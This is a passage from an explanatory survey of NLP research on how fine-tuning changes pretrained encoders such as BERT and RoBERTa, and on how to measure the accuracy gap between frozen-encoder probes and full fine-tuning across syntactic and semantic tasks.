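The result for parsing is surprising because probes find so much syntax in the frozen encoder. In the same study, a probe on pretrained BERT-base scored 95.5 on naming dependency links. But that probe is given two linked words and only has to name the relation, whereas a parser must also find each word's head. Merchant and colleagues suggest that building a whole tree takes more layers of processing, but leave the question open. Either way, high frozen accuracy on one part of a task does not mean that fine-tuning on the full task will leave the encoder mostly unchanged.

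### How the labels move apart

*A Closer Look at How Fine-tuning Changes BERT* (Zhou and Srikumar, 2021) examines the geometry of the hidden states. Its method divides the labelled vectors into clusters so that each cluster contains only one label and no two clusters overlap. If there are as many clusters as labels, a linear classifier can separate the labels. If there are more, at least one label occupies more than one separate region.

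In a BERT with only two layers and 4.4 million parameters, the parts of speech formed 3,936 clusters before fine-tuning and 20 afterwards. Accuracy rose only from 90.8% to 91.7%, because the probe was a multilayer network that could already classify most of the scattered clusters correctly. A linear probe would have had much more room to improve, so part of a gap between probing and fine-tuning can come from fine-tuning rearranging information into a form the probe can use.

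Before fine-tuning, BERT-base's representations of the training data were already linearly separable by label in four of the five tasks. Fine-tuning still moved every label further from its nearest neighbour, probably because the loss, −log p, keeps falling as the probability p of the correct label approaches 1. Training therefore continues to widen these distances even after every training example is classified correctly. Zhou and Srikumar suggest that the wider distances help on new sentences because more of the possible boundaries between two labels will then classify those sentences correctly.

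Representations in the upper layers moved much further than those in the lower layers, but they kept much of their structure. Zhou and Srikumar measured the distances between all pairs of labels before and after fine-tuning and correlated the two sets. Even for the upper layers the correlation stayed above 0.5, so labels that were close together in the pretrained encoder tended to remain relatively close.

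Fine-tuning that moves the labels of one task apart can push the labels of another together. Zhou and Srikumar fine-tuned BERT-base on different tasks and then trained the same kind of probe to predict a preposition's function. Two of the tasks classify what a preposition means in its sentence, one by its semantic role and the other by its function.

| BERT-base fine-tuned on | Average change in distance to the nearest other function label | Probe accuracy on function |
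|---|---|---|
| nothing (pretrained only) | – | 87.75 |
| preposition function | +5.29 | 89.58 |
| preposition role | +1.02 | 88.53 |
| parts of speech | −1.68 | 83.24 |

Part-of-speech tagging gives all prepositions the same label, so training on it moves their representations closer together. All 40 function labels moved closer to a neighbouring label, and the probe's score fell by 4.5 points. A fine-tuned encoder can therefore be worse than the pretrained one at a linguistic distinction that its new task does not require.

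### What happens to other linguistic information

Researchers disagree about how much an encoder loses in this way. Merchant and colleagues ran edge probes for eight kinds of linguistic label on their three fine-tuned encoders. Most scores fell, with the largest drop being 2.9 points, on semantic roles after SQuAD. The largest gain was 4.4 points, on phrase structure after parsing. For comparison, scores could vary by 0.7 points between fine-tuning runs, and a randomly initialised BERT scored 6 to 41 points below the pretrained one. They concluded that fine-tuning does not cause catastrophic forgetting, meaning the wholesale loss of earlier learning.

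Pérez-Mayos, Carlini and colleagues (2021), in *On the Evolution of Syntactic Information Encoded by BERT's Contextualized Representations*, explicitly reject this conclusion. They fine-tuned BERT-base on six tasks, five times each, and saved 30 copies of the encoder in the course of every run. On each copy they trained a structural probe, a method that John Hewitt and Christopher Manning introduced in 2019. It learns a matrix B for which

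‖B(hᵢ − hⱼ)‖²

comes close to the number of links between words i and j in the sentence's syntactic tree. Joining the words that lie closest together then gives a predicted tree, and the score is the percentage of correct links. Pérez-Mayos and colleagues probed layer 7, where earlier work had found the most syntax.

Early in training, fine-tuning on parsing improved the syntax trees that the probe recovered, and the improvement lasted. Part-of-speech tagging damaged them throughout. Pérez-Mayos and colleagues suggest that a word and its close neighbours usually determine its part of speech, so the task gives the encoder no reason to preserve whole trees. Question answering and paraphrase detection caused small, steady losses. Semantic role labelling lowered the probe's score by about 12 points at the start, although the probe's ranking of distances between words remained stable. The researchers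 still class the semantic tasks as mostly preserving syntax, which understates the damage from role labelling.

The two studies' results differ less than their conclusions suggest. Both found modest losses after fine-tuning on question answering and gains after fine-tuning on parsing. The large losses came from part-of-speech tagging and role labelling, which Merchant and colleagues did not fine-tune on. "No catastrophic forgetting" is a fair description of the results for their three tasks, but it does not hold for fine-tuning in general.

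The amount of training matters as well as the task. In *On the Importance of Data Size in Probing Fine-tuned Models*, Mehrafarin, Rajaee and Pilehvar (2022) fine-tuned BERT-base on datasets of very different sizes and on small samples of them. They then trained a linear probe on the top layer to detect swapped neighbouring words. On the pretrained encoder, such a probe scored 83.2%, compared with about 50% for guessing.

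| Fine-tuning task | Full dataset | Change after full dataset | Change after 7,000 examples | Change after 1,000 examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acceptability | 8,500 | +6.2 | +6.1 | +4.9 |
| Sentiment of film reviews | 67,000 | −5.8 | −4.9 | −3.2 |
| Inference (MNLI) | 393,000 | −19.5 | −8.8 | −3.1 |
| Duplicate questions | 364,000 | −29.1 | −5.7 | −3.0 |

After fine-tuning on the full duplicate-question dataset, the probe scored 54.1%, barely better than guessing. Fine-tuning on 7,000 examples of the same task lowered its score by only 5.7 points. Training on duplicate questions lowered probe accuracy far more than training on sentiment when each task used its full dataset, but most of that difference disappeared when the datasets were the same size.

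Fine-tuning on a larger dataset gives the encoder more varied examples and also more updates. To separate the two effects, Mehrafarin and colleagues trained one encoder on the full duplicate-question dataset for one epoch and another on only 7,000 of its examples for the same number of updates. The probe scored 73.3% after the first and 73.2% after the second, so the damage comes from the number of updates rather than the variety of examples.

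In Mehrafarin and colleagues' results for swapped words, fine-tuning on 7,000 acceptability judgments raised the score by 6.1 points, while fine-tuning on 7,000 MNLI examples lowered it by 8.8. These results do not support their argument that the task has little influence when the datasets are the same size. The task largely determined whether the score rose or fell, and the number of updates determined how far it fell.

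It is harder to establish whether the information a probe no longer recovers is gone from the encoder. Mosbach and colleagues, who also saw scores on swapped words fall after sentiment training, point out that a linear probe cannot distinguish information that has vanished from information that is no longer linearly separable. An edge probe can recover more, because it has a hidden layer and can use lower layers that fine-tuning barely changed. This may be another reason Merchant and colleagues found so little loss.

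Mosbach and colleagues also tested the fine-tuned encoders without training a new probe. They reattached the output layer that BERT and RoBERTa had used to predict masked words in pretraining. Predictions on ordinary text got worse, more so after fine-tuning on sentiment than on acceptability judgments. When they restored the pretrained layers one by one from the top, they found that the last layers were responsible. The old output layer no longer matched the vectors it received, so this test also leaves open whether the information was lost or only changed form.

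Mosbach and colleagues saw the largest probing gains after acceptability training when the probe read the special first token. A change in attention helps explain these gains. In RoBERTa, the training spread that token's attention in the last three layers over more of the sentence, so its vector could draw on more of the other tokens.

### How an untrained head distorts good features

These studies concern information that the new task does not need. Fine-tuning can also damage information that the task does need, and this damage appears on unfamiliar inputs. Merchant and colleagues found that fine-tuning on MNLI or SQuAD changed the encoder's vectors much more for inputs from that dataset than for ordinary Wikipedia sentences. A head that has adapted to the changed vectors must therefore also work on vectors that have changed less.

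Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues (2022), in *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution*, explain how this can lower accuracy. They call the vectors that the encoder passes to the head its features, and they analyse the simplest possible case, in which the encoder is a single matrix B and the head a vector v. The prediction for an input x is vᵀBx. With a squared loss and a step size η, one gradient update on an example with the correct answer y is

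B ← B + 2η (y − vᵀBx) v xᵀ

The update has three factors. The error y − vᵀBx is large at the start because the head is untrained, even if the features are perfect. The vector v sets the direction in which the features move, which is arbitrary at the start. The factor xᵀ limits the change to inputs that overlap with the training data. If an input u is orthogonal to every training example, then xᵀu = 0 and the features Bu do not change.

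Suppose, for example, that the correct answer is always x₁ + x₂ and the pretrained encoder already computes this sum, so B = (1, 1). The head is a single number v, whose ideal value is 1. All the training examples have x₂ = 0.

A probe keeps B fixed. It learns v = 1 from the training examples and is then right on all inputs, including those with x₂ alone. Full fine-tuning from v = 0 changes v and the first entry of B together. With very small steps, the difference between their squares stays constant, and training ends when their product is 1, at v ≈ 0.79 and B ≈ (1.27, 1). The model again fits the training examples exactly, since 0.79 × 1.27 ≈ 1, but for the input (0, 1) it now predicts 0.79 instead of 1. This error arises because fine-tuning increased the first entry of B, so v stopped short of the value of 1 that the unchanged second entry still needs.

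Kumar and colleagues prove a general version of this. If the pretrained features are good enough and the test inputs include directions missing from the training data, fine-tuning does worse than a probe on those inputs. This holds throughout training, so stopping early does not avoid the problem.

Kumar and colleagues tested the theory on image classifiers. On new images from the same source as the training data, fine-tuning averaged 85.1% accuracy and a linear probe 82.9%. On ten datasets of a different kind, such as photographs after training on sketches, fine-tuning fell to 59.3% and the probe to 66.2%. The probe was still more accurate when they chose the best stopping point for fine-tuning using the shifted test data. In one dataset, fine-tuning moved the features an average distance of 0.0188 for familiar images and 0.0167 for shifted ones. The difference is in the predicted direction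 but small for an effect that should explain several points of accuracy.

The result depends on the conditions of the theorem. With a weaker pretrained encoder, fine-tuning beat the probe on shifted animal pictures by 71% to 66%. It was also more accurate, by 92.3% to 82.7%, when the new test images closely resembled the old ones. *On the Robustness Tradeoff in Fine-Tuning* (2025), which compared seven ways to adapt a pretrained model, found the opposite of the average that Kumar and colleagues reported. On data from new domains, linear probing had the lowest accuracy, at 61%, and full fine-tuning the highest, at 73%. Distortion can therefore make fine-tuning less accurate than a probe, but this does not always happen on new data.

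### Training the head first

If the untrained head causes the distortion, training it before the encoder should help. In the small example, a head that starts at v = 1 makes no errors, so the gradient is zero and B stays intact. Kumar and colleagues recommend training a linear probe first, then fine-tuning the whole model with the probe as the initial head. On their image datasets, this averaged 85.7% accuracy on familiar data and 68.9% on shifted data, better than either method alone. The features moved about a twentieth as far as in ordinary fine-tuning.

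Tomihari and Sato tested the procedure on a language model, RoBERTa-base. Under their formula, the hidden states should move less because a trained head makes smaller errors δ and has much larger weights. On RTE, another task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another, the overall size of the head's weights rose from 0.8 to 31 during probing. The gradient passes through the head to reach the hidden states, and the resulting change in those states passes through the head again to affect the prediction. The effect on the prediction therefore grows with the square of the head's size, while the effect on the hidden states grows only in proportion to it. With a large head, a small movement of the hidden states is enough to correct an error.

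The hidden states did move less, but the gains in accuracy were uneven. The results are averages over five runs. Acceptability is scored as a correlation multiplied by 100, and the others as percentages of correct answers.

| Task | Probe | Full fine-tuning | Head first, then full fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment (SST-2) | 86.31 | 92.41 | 94.52 |
| Inference (RTE) | 57.69 | 74.73 | 76.75 |
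| Inference (CB) | 77.86 | 81.43 | 84.64 |
| Word meaning in context (WiC) | 61.32 | 65.89 | 66.14 |
| Acceptability (CoLA) | 46.27 | 58.75 | 57.95 |
| Paraphrase (MRPC) | 73.09 | 88.14 | 87.60 |

The gain from training the head first is clearly larger than the variation between runs only on sentiment. The CB test set has 57 items, so the gain of 3.2 points there is about two more correct answers. On acceptability and paraphrase, ordinary fine-tuning did slightly better. Tomihari and Sato report that training the head first also helped on sentiment data from new sources, as the theory predicts. For linguistic tasks on familiar data, though, starting with an untrained head seems to do little harm.

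### Fine-tuned accuracy as an upper bound

Other methods that start from the same pretrained parameters can score higher than full fine-tuning, so fine-tuned accuracy is not an upper bound on what the encoder can achieve. Training the head first raises accuracy on sentiment by 2.1 points. In Zhou and Srikumar's experiments, fine-tuning a four-layer BERT on preposition function lowered a probe's accuracy on that same task from 86.3% to 85.1%. This was the only such case they found, and they could not establish the cause.

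In more recent comparisons, too, neither method always scores higher. In *Fine-Tuning Without Gradients?* (2026), classifiers on a frozen encoder averaged 0.3 to 0.6 points above full fine-tuning on the datasets used to develop the method. On six held-out datasets, they were 0.5 points ahead with 512 labels and 0.4 behind with 8,192, but neither difference was statistically clear.

Fine-tuned accuracy also depends heavily on the labelled data. *From Confusion to Clarity* (2026) reports fine-tuning RoBERTa-base and ModernBERT-base to classify texts from the online retailer Flipkart. When trained on 10% of the examples, they scored 31.8 and 23.2 out of 100. When trained on all the examples, with a fifth of the labels replaced with different ones, they scored 61.0 and 60.0. Each encoder started both runs from the same pretrained parameters, so the difference in its scores reflects the training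 data, not what it learned in pretraining.

The fine-tuned score therefore measures what one training procedure achieved with a particular head, set of labels and number of updates. Neither RoBERTa's fine-tuned parsing score of 95 nor its frozen score of 82 is an upper limit on the syntactic information in its pretrained parameters.

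## Measuring the gap between frozen and fine-tuned accuracy

The first comparisons of the two methods mostly found gaps much smaller than the 13 points between RoBERTa's frozen and fine-tuned parsing scores. In 2018, BERT's developers tried both methods on named entity recognition, which means finding the names of people, places and organisations in a text. They measured F1, the harmonic mean of the percentage of predicted names that are right and the percentage of real names that the model found. Fine-tuned BERT-base scored 96.4 on held-out news text. With the encoder frozen, it scored 91.0 when the head received only the looked-up token vectors, 94.9 with the last layer, and 96.1 with the last four layers joined. The gap therefore ranged from 5.4 points to 0.3, depending on which vectors the head received.

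The frozen encoder also had the stronger head. BERT's developers put a two-layer bidirectional recurrent network between the frozen vectors and the output, whereas the fine-tuned encoder had only an output layer. In *To Tune or Not to Tune?*, Peters, Ruder and Smith (2019) likewise added large task-specific networks to the frozen encoder on seven datasets. They found the two methods comparable in most cases.

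| Task for BERT-base | Frozen | Fine-tuned | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Named entities | 92.2 | 92.4 | 0.2 |
| Sentiment (SST-2) | 93.0 | 93.5 | 0.5 |
| Inference (MNLI) | 84.6 | 84.6 | 0.0 |
| Inference (SICK-E) | 84.8 | 85.8 | 1.0 |
| Similarity (SICK-R) | 86.4 | 88.7 | 2.3 |
| Similarity (STS-B) | 82.9 | 87.1 | 4.2 |
| Paraphrase (MRPC) | 78.1 | 84.8 | 6.7 |

The three largest gaps are on tasks that involve judging how close two sentences are in meaning. Peters and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning works well on these tasks because they resemble part of BERT's pretraining, in which the model predicted whether one stretch of text follows another. ELMo's pretraining had no such task, and its frozen encoder scored higher than the fine-tuned one on six of the seven datasets, by up to about 3 points.

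These small gaps show that freezing the encoder can save computing time with little loss of accuracy. They are weaker evidence about what BERT learned in pretraining, because a large head can learn much of a task from the labelled examples. Later studies of linguistic knowledge mostly used simple probes and found larger gaps.

### Absolute, relative and normalized gaps

Researchers express the gap in three ways. Let A_frozen be the frozen accuracy, A_tuned the fine-tuned accuracy and A_random the random-encoder baseline. Then

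absolute gap = A_tuned − A_frozen

relative gap = (A_tuned − A_frozen) / A_tuned

E = (A_frozen − A_random) / (A_tuned − A_random)

For RoBERTa-base on syntactic dependencies, Wu and colleagues report 95.2 after fine-tuning and 81.7 with a probe. The absolute gap is 13.5 points, and the relative gap is 13.5 / 95.2, or 14.2%.

The absolute and relative gaps both depend heavily on the metric. Wu and colleagues also counted the sentences in which the parser got every link and label right. On that measure the same two parsers score 50.3 and 13.9, so the absolute gap is 36.4 points and the relative gap is 72%, compared with 14% on individual words. Most of the change comes from requiring every word in a sentence to be right. If errors were independent, a parser that is right on 95.2% of words would get a whole 20-word sentence right 37% of the time, and one that is right on 81.7% would do so only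 2% of the time.

The normalized score E, which Griffiths and Musolesi call the emergence score, takes account of what a probe can achieve without any pretraining. It is 0 if the frozen encoder does no better than an untrained one and 1 if it does as well as the fine-tuned model. Their model with 18.9 million parameters in its layers scored 43.6 frozen and 63.8 fine-tuned on a semantic role task, and an untrained copy scored 25.5. Therefore

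E = (43.6 − 25.5) / (63.8 − 25.5) = 18.1 / 38.3 = 0.47

The frozen model reaches 68% of the fine-tuned score, but an untrained model already reaches 40% of it. Measured from the untrained model's level, the frozen model covers slightly less than half of the distance to the fine-tuned one. The remaining part is

1 − E = absolute gap / (A_tuned − A_random) = 20.2 / 38.3 = 0.53

so 1 − E is a relative gap that starts counting at the random baseline instead of at zero.

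The 0.47 does not measure the share of the fine-tuned model's knowledge that came from pretraining, because the random baseline in the formula keeps the untrained layers frozen. An untrained model whose layers could also learn from the labels would probably score above 25.5, and E includes any such gain in the improvement from fine-tuning. Griffiths and Musolesi do not report results for such a model, so their scores cannot show how much of the fine-tuned model's accuracy depends on pretraining and how much any transformer would have gained from the labelled questions alone.

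All three measures also fail to show whether a difference in the gap comes from the frozen score or the fine-tuned one. *A Diversity Diet for a Healthier Model* (2026) compares French encoders pretrained on deliberately varied text with encoders pretrained on a random selection. It finds no clear difference between them after full fine-tuning, but with the encoders frozen, those trained on varied text did markedly better on two language-understanding tasks. Their gap on those tasks is smaller only because their frozen scores are higher.

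### Semantic roles at four model sizes

Griffiths and Musolesi trained four decoder-only models from scratch on the same 103 million tokens of Wikipedia text and tested them on semantic roles by asking questions. Given "The dog took a long walk in the park" and the question "Who took a walk?", the model has to mark "the dog". The head consists of two vectors, one that scores each token as the start of the answer and one that scores it as the end. F1 measures the overlap between the predicted and correct words. Each score in the table is an average over five runs, and the relative gaps are calculated from these scores.

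| Parameters in the layers | Random | Frozen | Fine-tuned | Gap | Relative gap | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 million | 24.2 | 36.4 | 44.6 | 8.2 | 18% | 0.60 |
| 3.2 million | 25.3 | 39.6 | 53.3 | 13.7 | 26% | 0.51 |
| 18.9 million | 25.5 | 43.6 | 63.8 | 20.2 | 32% | 0.47 |
| 56.7 million | 26.1 | 44.7 | 65.8 | 21.1 | 32% | 0.47 |

By every measure, the frozen model falls further behind the fine-tuned one as size increases, although the gap is nearly the same for the two largest models. The frozen score still rises with each increase in size, and its lead over the random baseline grows from about 12 points to nearly 19. Griffiths and Musolesi understate this growth when they describe the lead as roughly constant. E falls because the fine-tuned score rises much faster, by 21 points from the smallest model to the largest. A larger model can therefore have a lower E even if it learned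 more about semantic roles in pretraining.

The "frozen" scores need a further qualification because the table of token vectors stayed trainable, both in this condition and in the random baseline. Training could therefore change the inputs to the fixed layers. The table is also large compared with these models. In the smallest one, it holds almost 4 million parameters and the layers hold 0.4 million, so the frozen condition trained about nine-tenths of the network. In the 18.9-million-parameter model, it trained more than 15 million parameters.

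In a stricter test, Griffiths and Musolesi froze the whole table except for the vector of the separator between question and sentence.

| Parameters in the layers | Pretrained | Random | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 million | 23.9 | 24.4 | −0.5 |
| 3.2 million | 27.9 | 27.4 | +0.5 |
| 18.9 million | 30.5 | 27.8 | +2.7 |
| 56.7 million | 31.6 | 28.0 | +3.6 |

The lead over the random baseline shrinks from 12–19 points to less than 4, and is statistically distinguishable from zero only for the two largest models. Recalculating E with these scores and the same fine-tuned scores gives about zero for the two smallest models, 0.08 for the third and 0.10 for the largest. E therefore rises with model size when the token vectors are fixed, whereas it falls when they are trainable.

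The first test probably overstates what the pretrained layers supply on their own, because its trainable token vectors let the probe adapt the input to the task. The stricter test probably understates it, because only a single vector can adapt to the question format. Griffiths and Musolesi think this bottleneck is most severe in the small models, which have only two or four layers to pass the information along.

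In a third check, which left the input unchanged, they trained probes on single layers of the unmodified models, using 500 examples. The best layer scored 17.2, 22.5, 26.3 and 30.8 from the smallest model to the largest, and the layers scored about 10 points more than the token vectors below them. These scores come from far fewer examples, so they can't be used in the formula for E. Like the results of both other tests, they indicate that a probe can extract more information about semantic roles from the larger models.

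### Syntax and semantics in RoBERTa

Wu and colleagues used the gap to compare two kinds of linguistic knowledge, with syntactic and semantic dependency parsing as the tasks. Semantic dependency parsing links words by their roles in the meaning of the sentence. In a sentence about a technique that is "almost impossible to apply to other crops", the semantic graph links "apply" directly to "technique" and "crops", while the syntactic tree connects them only through other words. The semantic graph also leaves out words with little meaning of their own, such as "to", and a word in it can depend on several others at once.

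Both tasks use text from the Wall Street Journal, with about 40,000 training sentences for syntax and 34,000 for semantics. The metric for syntax is the labelled attachment score, and for semantics it is F1 over labelled links. Wu and colleagues ran every setting three times, and the scores varied by 0.2 points or less.

| Encoder and task | Frozen | Fine-tuned | Gap | Relative gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
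| RoBERTa-base, syntactic | 81.7 | 95.2 | 13.5 | 14.2% |
| RoBERTa-base, semantic | 70.7 | 94.2 | 23.5 | 24.9% |
| RoBERTa-large, syntactic | 77.7 | 95.3 | 17.6 | 18.5% |
| RoBERTa-large, semantic | 67.7 | 94.4 | 26.7 | 28.3% |

The gap is 9 to 10 points wider for semantics than for syntax in both model sizes. A single run with BERT-base gave gaps of 13.6 points for syntax and 23.2 for semantics, almost the same as RoBERTa-base. Wu and colleagues conclude that pretraining makes syntax readily accessible, but not semantics.

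The researchers had not expected the effect of model size. RoBERTa-large scores lower than RoBERTa-base when frozen, by 4 points on syntax and 3 on semantics, but slightly higher when fine-tuned. Griffiths and Musolesi also found that the gap widens with size, but in their results the frozen scores rose, only more slowly than the fine-tuned ones.

These gaps also include the effect of the extra layers in the fine-tuned parser's head, which Wu and colleagues left out of the probe to keep it from learning the task. Separating this effect from that of training the encoder would take two more experiments, one using a frozen encoder with the extra layers and the other a fine-tuned encoder without them.

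Peters and colleagues tested ELMo on named entity recognition with a small and a large head, each with the encoder frozen and fine-tuned. The small head was a CRF, an output layer that predicts all the labels in a sentence jointly, and the large head added a recurrent network below the CRF. For fine-tuning, they unfroze the encoder gradually from the top layer down.

| ELMo on named entities | Small head | Large head |
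|---|---|---|
| Frozen | 91.9 | 95.5 |
| Fine-tuned | 95.5 | 95.2 |

Fine-tuning raises accuracy by 3.6 points with the small head but lowers it by 0.3 with the large one. If someone compared only the frozen encoder with the small head to the fine-tuned encoder with the large head, as Wu and colleagues did for parsing, they would find a gap of 3.3 points. No single division of that gap between encoder and head would be correct, because whichever change is made first, fine-tuning or enlarging the head, accounts for all of it.

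These numbers don't show how much of RoBERTa's gap the prediction head explains. In Hewitt and Liang's experiments on ELMo, adding hidden layers to the probe improved the detection of syntactic heads by about 5 points, so the effect on parsing may be considerable. The contrast between syntax and semantics is more reliable, because the probe lacked the extra layers in both tasks. It would mislead only if those layers help semantic parsing much more than syntactic parsing. This is possible because a syntactic parser can correct doubtful links using the rule that every word has exactly one head, while a semantic parser scores each possible link separately.

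The comparison also lacks a random baseline, which could change the result. If, hypothetically, an untrained RoBERTa scored 50 on syntax and 15 on semantics, E would be 0.70 for both tasks. An untrained encoder could well do better on syntax, where many links join neighbouring words. Without the real baselines, we can't rule out that the wider gap partly reflects a task that is harder for any linear probe.

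### Whether frozen encoders contain semantic roles

Other researchers have extracted semantic roles from frozen encoders with considerable success. In *A Matter of Framing*, Kuznetsov and Gurevych (2020) used a linear probe to predict the role that one word plays for another, such as "I" for "saw" in "I saw a cat", from the vectors of the two words. They used a multilingual version of BERT-base and three systems of roles. PropBank has numbered roles that follow syntax closely. VerbNet has around 30 general roles, such as Agent and Instrument. FrameNet has roles for particular situations, such as Buyer and Seller for a purchase.

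| System of roles | Labels in English | Accuracy in English | Labels in German | Accuracy in German |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PropBank | 5 | 96% | 10 | 71% |
| VerbNet | 23 | 94% | 29 | 73% |
| FrameNet | 189 | 92% | 300 | 59% |

PropBank's 96% is the least surprising result, since knowing a verb's subject and object is almost enough to choose among five labels. The 92% accuracy on FrameNet's 189 labels is harder to explain by syntax alone. Kuznetsov and Gurevych attribute the lower German scores to a lack of training data, as they had 5,500 labelled roles in German and 23,900 in English. If they are right, more labelled data would raise the frozen accuracy and shrink the gap without any change to the encoder.

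Conia and Navigli (2022), in *Probing for Predicate Argument Structures in Pretrained Language Models*, made the task harder by giving the probe only the verb's vector and having it predict which roles occur with that verb in the sentence. A linear probe scored 85.7 on BERT-base and 72.8 on a randomly initialised copy. A nonlinear probe scored 89.4 and 75.9. The baseline is high because most verbs occur with one of the two most common roles, so a probe can guess them. Pretraining adds about 13 points with either probe, which suggests that the nonlinear probe scores higher because of its own capacity. The frozen vector of a verb must contain some information about who and what takes part in the event, since both probes scored lower on the random copies.

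Conia and Navigli also built a complete role labeller on a frozen encoder, with stacked recurrent layers as the head. It scored 92.2 with BERT-base and 92.8 with BERT-large. In the same year, *Transition-based Semantic Role Labeling with Pointer Networks* (2022) reported the best results up to then in three of five languages, also using frozen BERT vectors and a powerful head. One of the systems in its comparison fine-tuned BERT.

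These scores look irreconcilable with the 70.7 that Wu and colleagues measured, but the tasks and heads behind them differ.

| Study | The input to the head | What the head predicts | Type of head | Frozen score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wu and colleagues | all words | every semantic link and its label | linear | 70.7 |
| Kuznetsov and Gurevych | two linked words | the role | linear | 92 to 96 |
| Conia and Navigli, probe | one verb | the roles that occur with it | linear | 85.7 |
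| Conia and Navigli, full system | all words | verb senses and roles | recurrent | 92.2 |

In a 20-word sentence, Wu and colleagues' parser has to decide whether a link exists for each of 380 ordered word pairs. Kuznetsov and Gurevych's probe starts from a pair that annotators have already chosen. The two results suggest that a linear probe can name a semantic role much more easily than it can find the words that the role connects. Conia and Navigli's full system finds and names roles from the same kind of frozen vectors, but its recurrent layers can combine information from the whole sentence, so some of its success may come from those layers rather than the frozen vectors.

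The claim that pretraining does not bring semantics to the surface is therefore too broad. A linear probe gets most roles right when it is given the relevant words, and it still reaches 70.7 when it must choose from all words. Wu and colleagues showed only that, with a linear head, a frozen RoBERTa lags further behind its fine-tuned version on whole semantic graphs than on whole syntactic trees. The other studies do not contradict this, because none measured a fine-tuned encoder with the same head on the same task.

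### Cases where the frozen encoder wins

The gap can also be negative. In *Type and Complexity Signals in Multilingual Question Representations*, Kokot and Poelman (2025) trained models to distinguish yes/no questions from questions with words like "who" or "when". Their encoder was Glot500-m, a 12-layer transformer that covers 511 languages. The probe and the fine-tuned model had the same kind of head, a small network with one hidden layer. They trained a probe on each layer of the frozen encoder and reported the best one.

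| Language | Questions in total | Frozen, best layer | Fine-tuned | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arabic | 1,116 | 85.7 | 74.1 | −11.6 |
| Indonesian | 1,136 | 80.9 | 73.6 | −7.3 |
| English | 1,374 | 97.3 | 91.8 | −5.5 |
| Finnish | 1,368 | 94.5 | 92.3 | −2.2 |
| Russian | 1,376 | 97.3 | 96.4 | −0.9 |
| Japanese | 1,329 | 82.6 | 88.0 | +5.4 |
| Korean | 921 | 76.4 | 91.1 | +14.7 |

The frozen encoder did better in five of the seven languages, but some of these leads are too small to mean much. Kokot and Poelman set aside 15% of the questions for testing, about 200 in the larger languages, so Russian's lead of 0.9 points amounts to one or two questions. Reporting the best of 12 layers also favours the probe. If 12 equally good probes were scored on 200 questions each and their errors were independent, the best score would be expected to be about 3 points above the average by chance. Probes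 on neighbouring layers make similar errors, so the actual advantage from choosing the best layer is probably smaller, but it could account for the leads in Finnish and Russian, though not the one in Arabic.

Small datasets may explain the larger leads. Kokot and Poelman had about 640 to 960 training questions in each language after setting aside others for validation and testing. They updated the model once for every 32 to 64 questions, which gives Arabic between 12 and 24 updates per pass through the data. The probe had to learn only a small head from these questions, while fine-tuning also had to adjust the encoder.

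Fine-tuning failed to learn something easy in Arabic, which often marks a yes/no question with a separate word, *hal*. A classifier with no encoder, given only weighted counts of the tokens in each question, reached 97.4%, so the cue was present in the input and learnable from a dataset of this size. The fine-tuned model reached only 74.1%. Because that score reflects how the training went, it doesn't measure what Glot500-m can do with Arabic questions.

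Dataset size cannot be the whole explanation, because Korean has the fewest questions and gains the most from fine-tuning. Kokot and Poelman propose that fine-tuning helps where the information is unstable from layer to layer and hurts accuracy where the frozen encoder already represents it clearly. Their own results fit this poorly, since probe accuracy varies most between layers in Arabic, where fine-tuning did worst, and only moderately in Korean, where it did best. Another possible explanation is that an untrained head distorts the pretrained features, though that effect mainly appears on test data unlike the training data.

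Chance is harder to rule out, because Kokot and Poelman report only one fine-tuned score per language, and fine-tuning on small datasets can vary a great deal from run to run. BERT's developers found BERT-large unstable on such datasets, so they fine-tuned it several times and kept the model that did best on the validation data. An unlucky run in Arabic and a lucky one in Korean would produce the same irregular pattern, and only repeated runs could show whether that happened.

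Kokot and Poelman also predicted measures of a question's grammatical complexity, with mixed results. For syntactic tree depth, the lowest error across the seven languages was 0.002 with a probe and 0.017 after fine-tuning. For the average distance between a word and its head, it was 0.013 with a probe and 0.002 after fine-tuning. The best language often differs between the two methods. For tree depth, it was Korean with the probe and Russian after fine-tuning, so subtracting the two errors does not give a gap for any language.

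### What a fair comparison holds constant

Ideally, the two scores would differ only in whether training updates the encoder. The main studies depart from this in different ways.

| Study | Head | Learning rate | Runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peters and colleagues | larger for the frozen encoder | tuned for each method | five on named entities |
| Wu and colleagues | larger for the fine-tuned encoder | 0.00002 for both | three |
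| Griffiths and Musolesi | same | 0.001 frozen, 0.00001 to 0.00004 fine-tuned | five |
| Kokot and Poelman | same, but the probe tries every layer | 0.001 for heads, 0.00001 for the encoder | one score per language |

Using the same head in both conditions is the most important requirement for a study of linguistic knowledge. Vilares, Strzyz and colleagues (2020) show in *Parsing as Pretraining* that this is possible even for full parsing. They rewrote syntactic trees as one label per word, so that a single layer could produce a complete parse, and trained this layer with the encoder both frozen and unfrozen. Peters and colleagues found that extra layers help a frozen encoder and slightly hurt a fine-tuned one, so a shared head puts one of the methods at a disadvantage. When the goal is to choose a method for practical use rather than to learn what training does to the encoder, it may be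 fairer to give each method its best head.

The head's input needs the same care. In *Fine-Tuning Without Gradients?*, a linear probe classified the sentiment of SST-2 film reviews with 87.9% accuracy, and with 92.1% when a prompt accompanied the text. Full fine-tuning scored 94.2%, so the prompt cut the gap from 6.3 points to 2.1. On longer film reviews from IMDB, the prompt lowered the probe's accuracy from 91.1% to 89.4% and widened the gap from 3.2 points to 4.9. If only one of the two conditions has a prompt, a change in the gap may come from the prompt rather than the encoder's training.

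Both methods should also be trained on the same labelled examples and evaluated on the same test set. The textbook *Natural Language Processing* (2026) has students use the same documents, data splits and labels when they compare a frozen encoder with a word-count classifier. A word-count classifier is also worth including in any comparison with fine-tuning. In Kokot and Poelman's Arabic results, it reveals that both neural scores are low. The amount of data affects the two methods differently, so a gap measured at one dataset size may not hold at another. Studies that report several sizes are therefore more informative.

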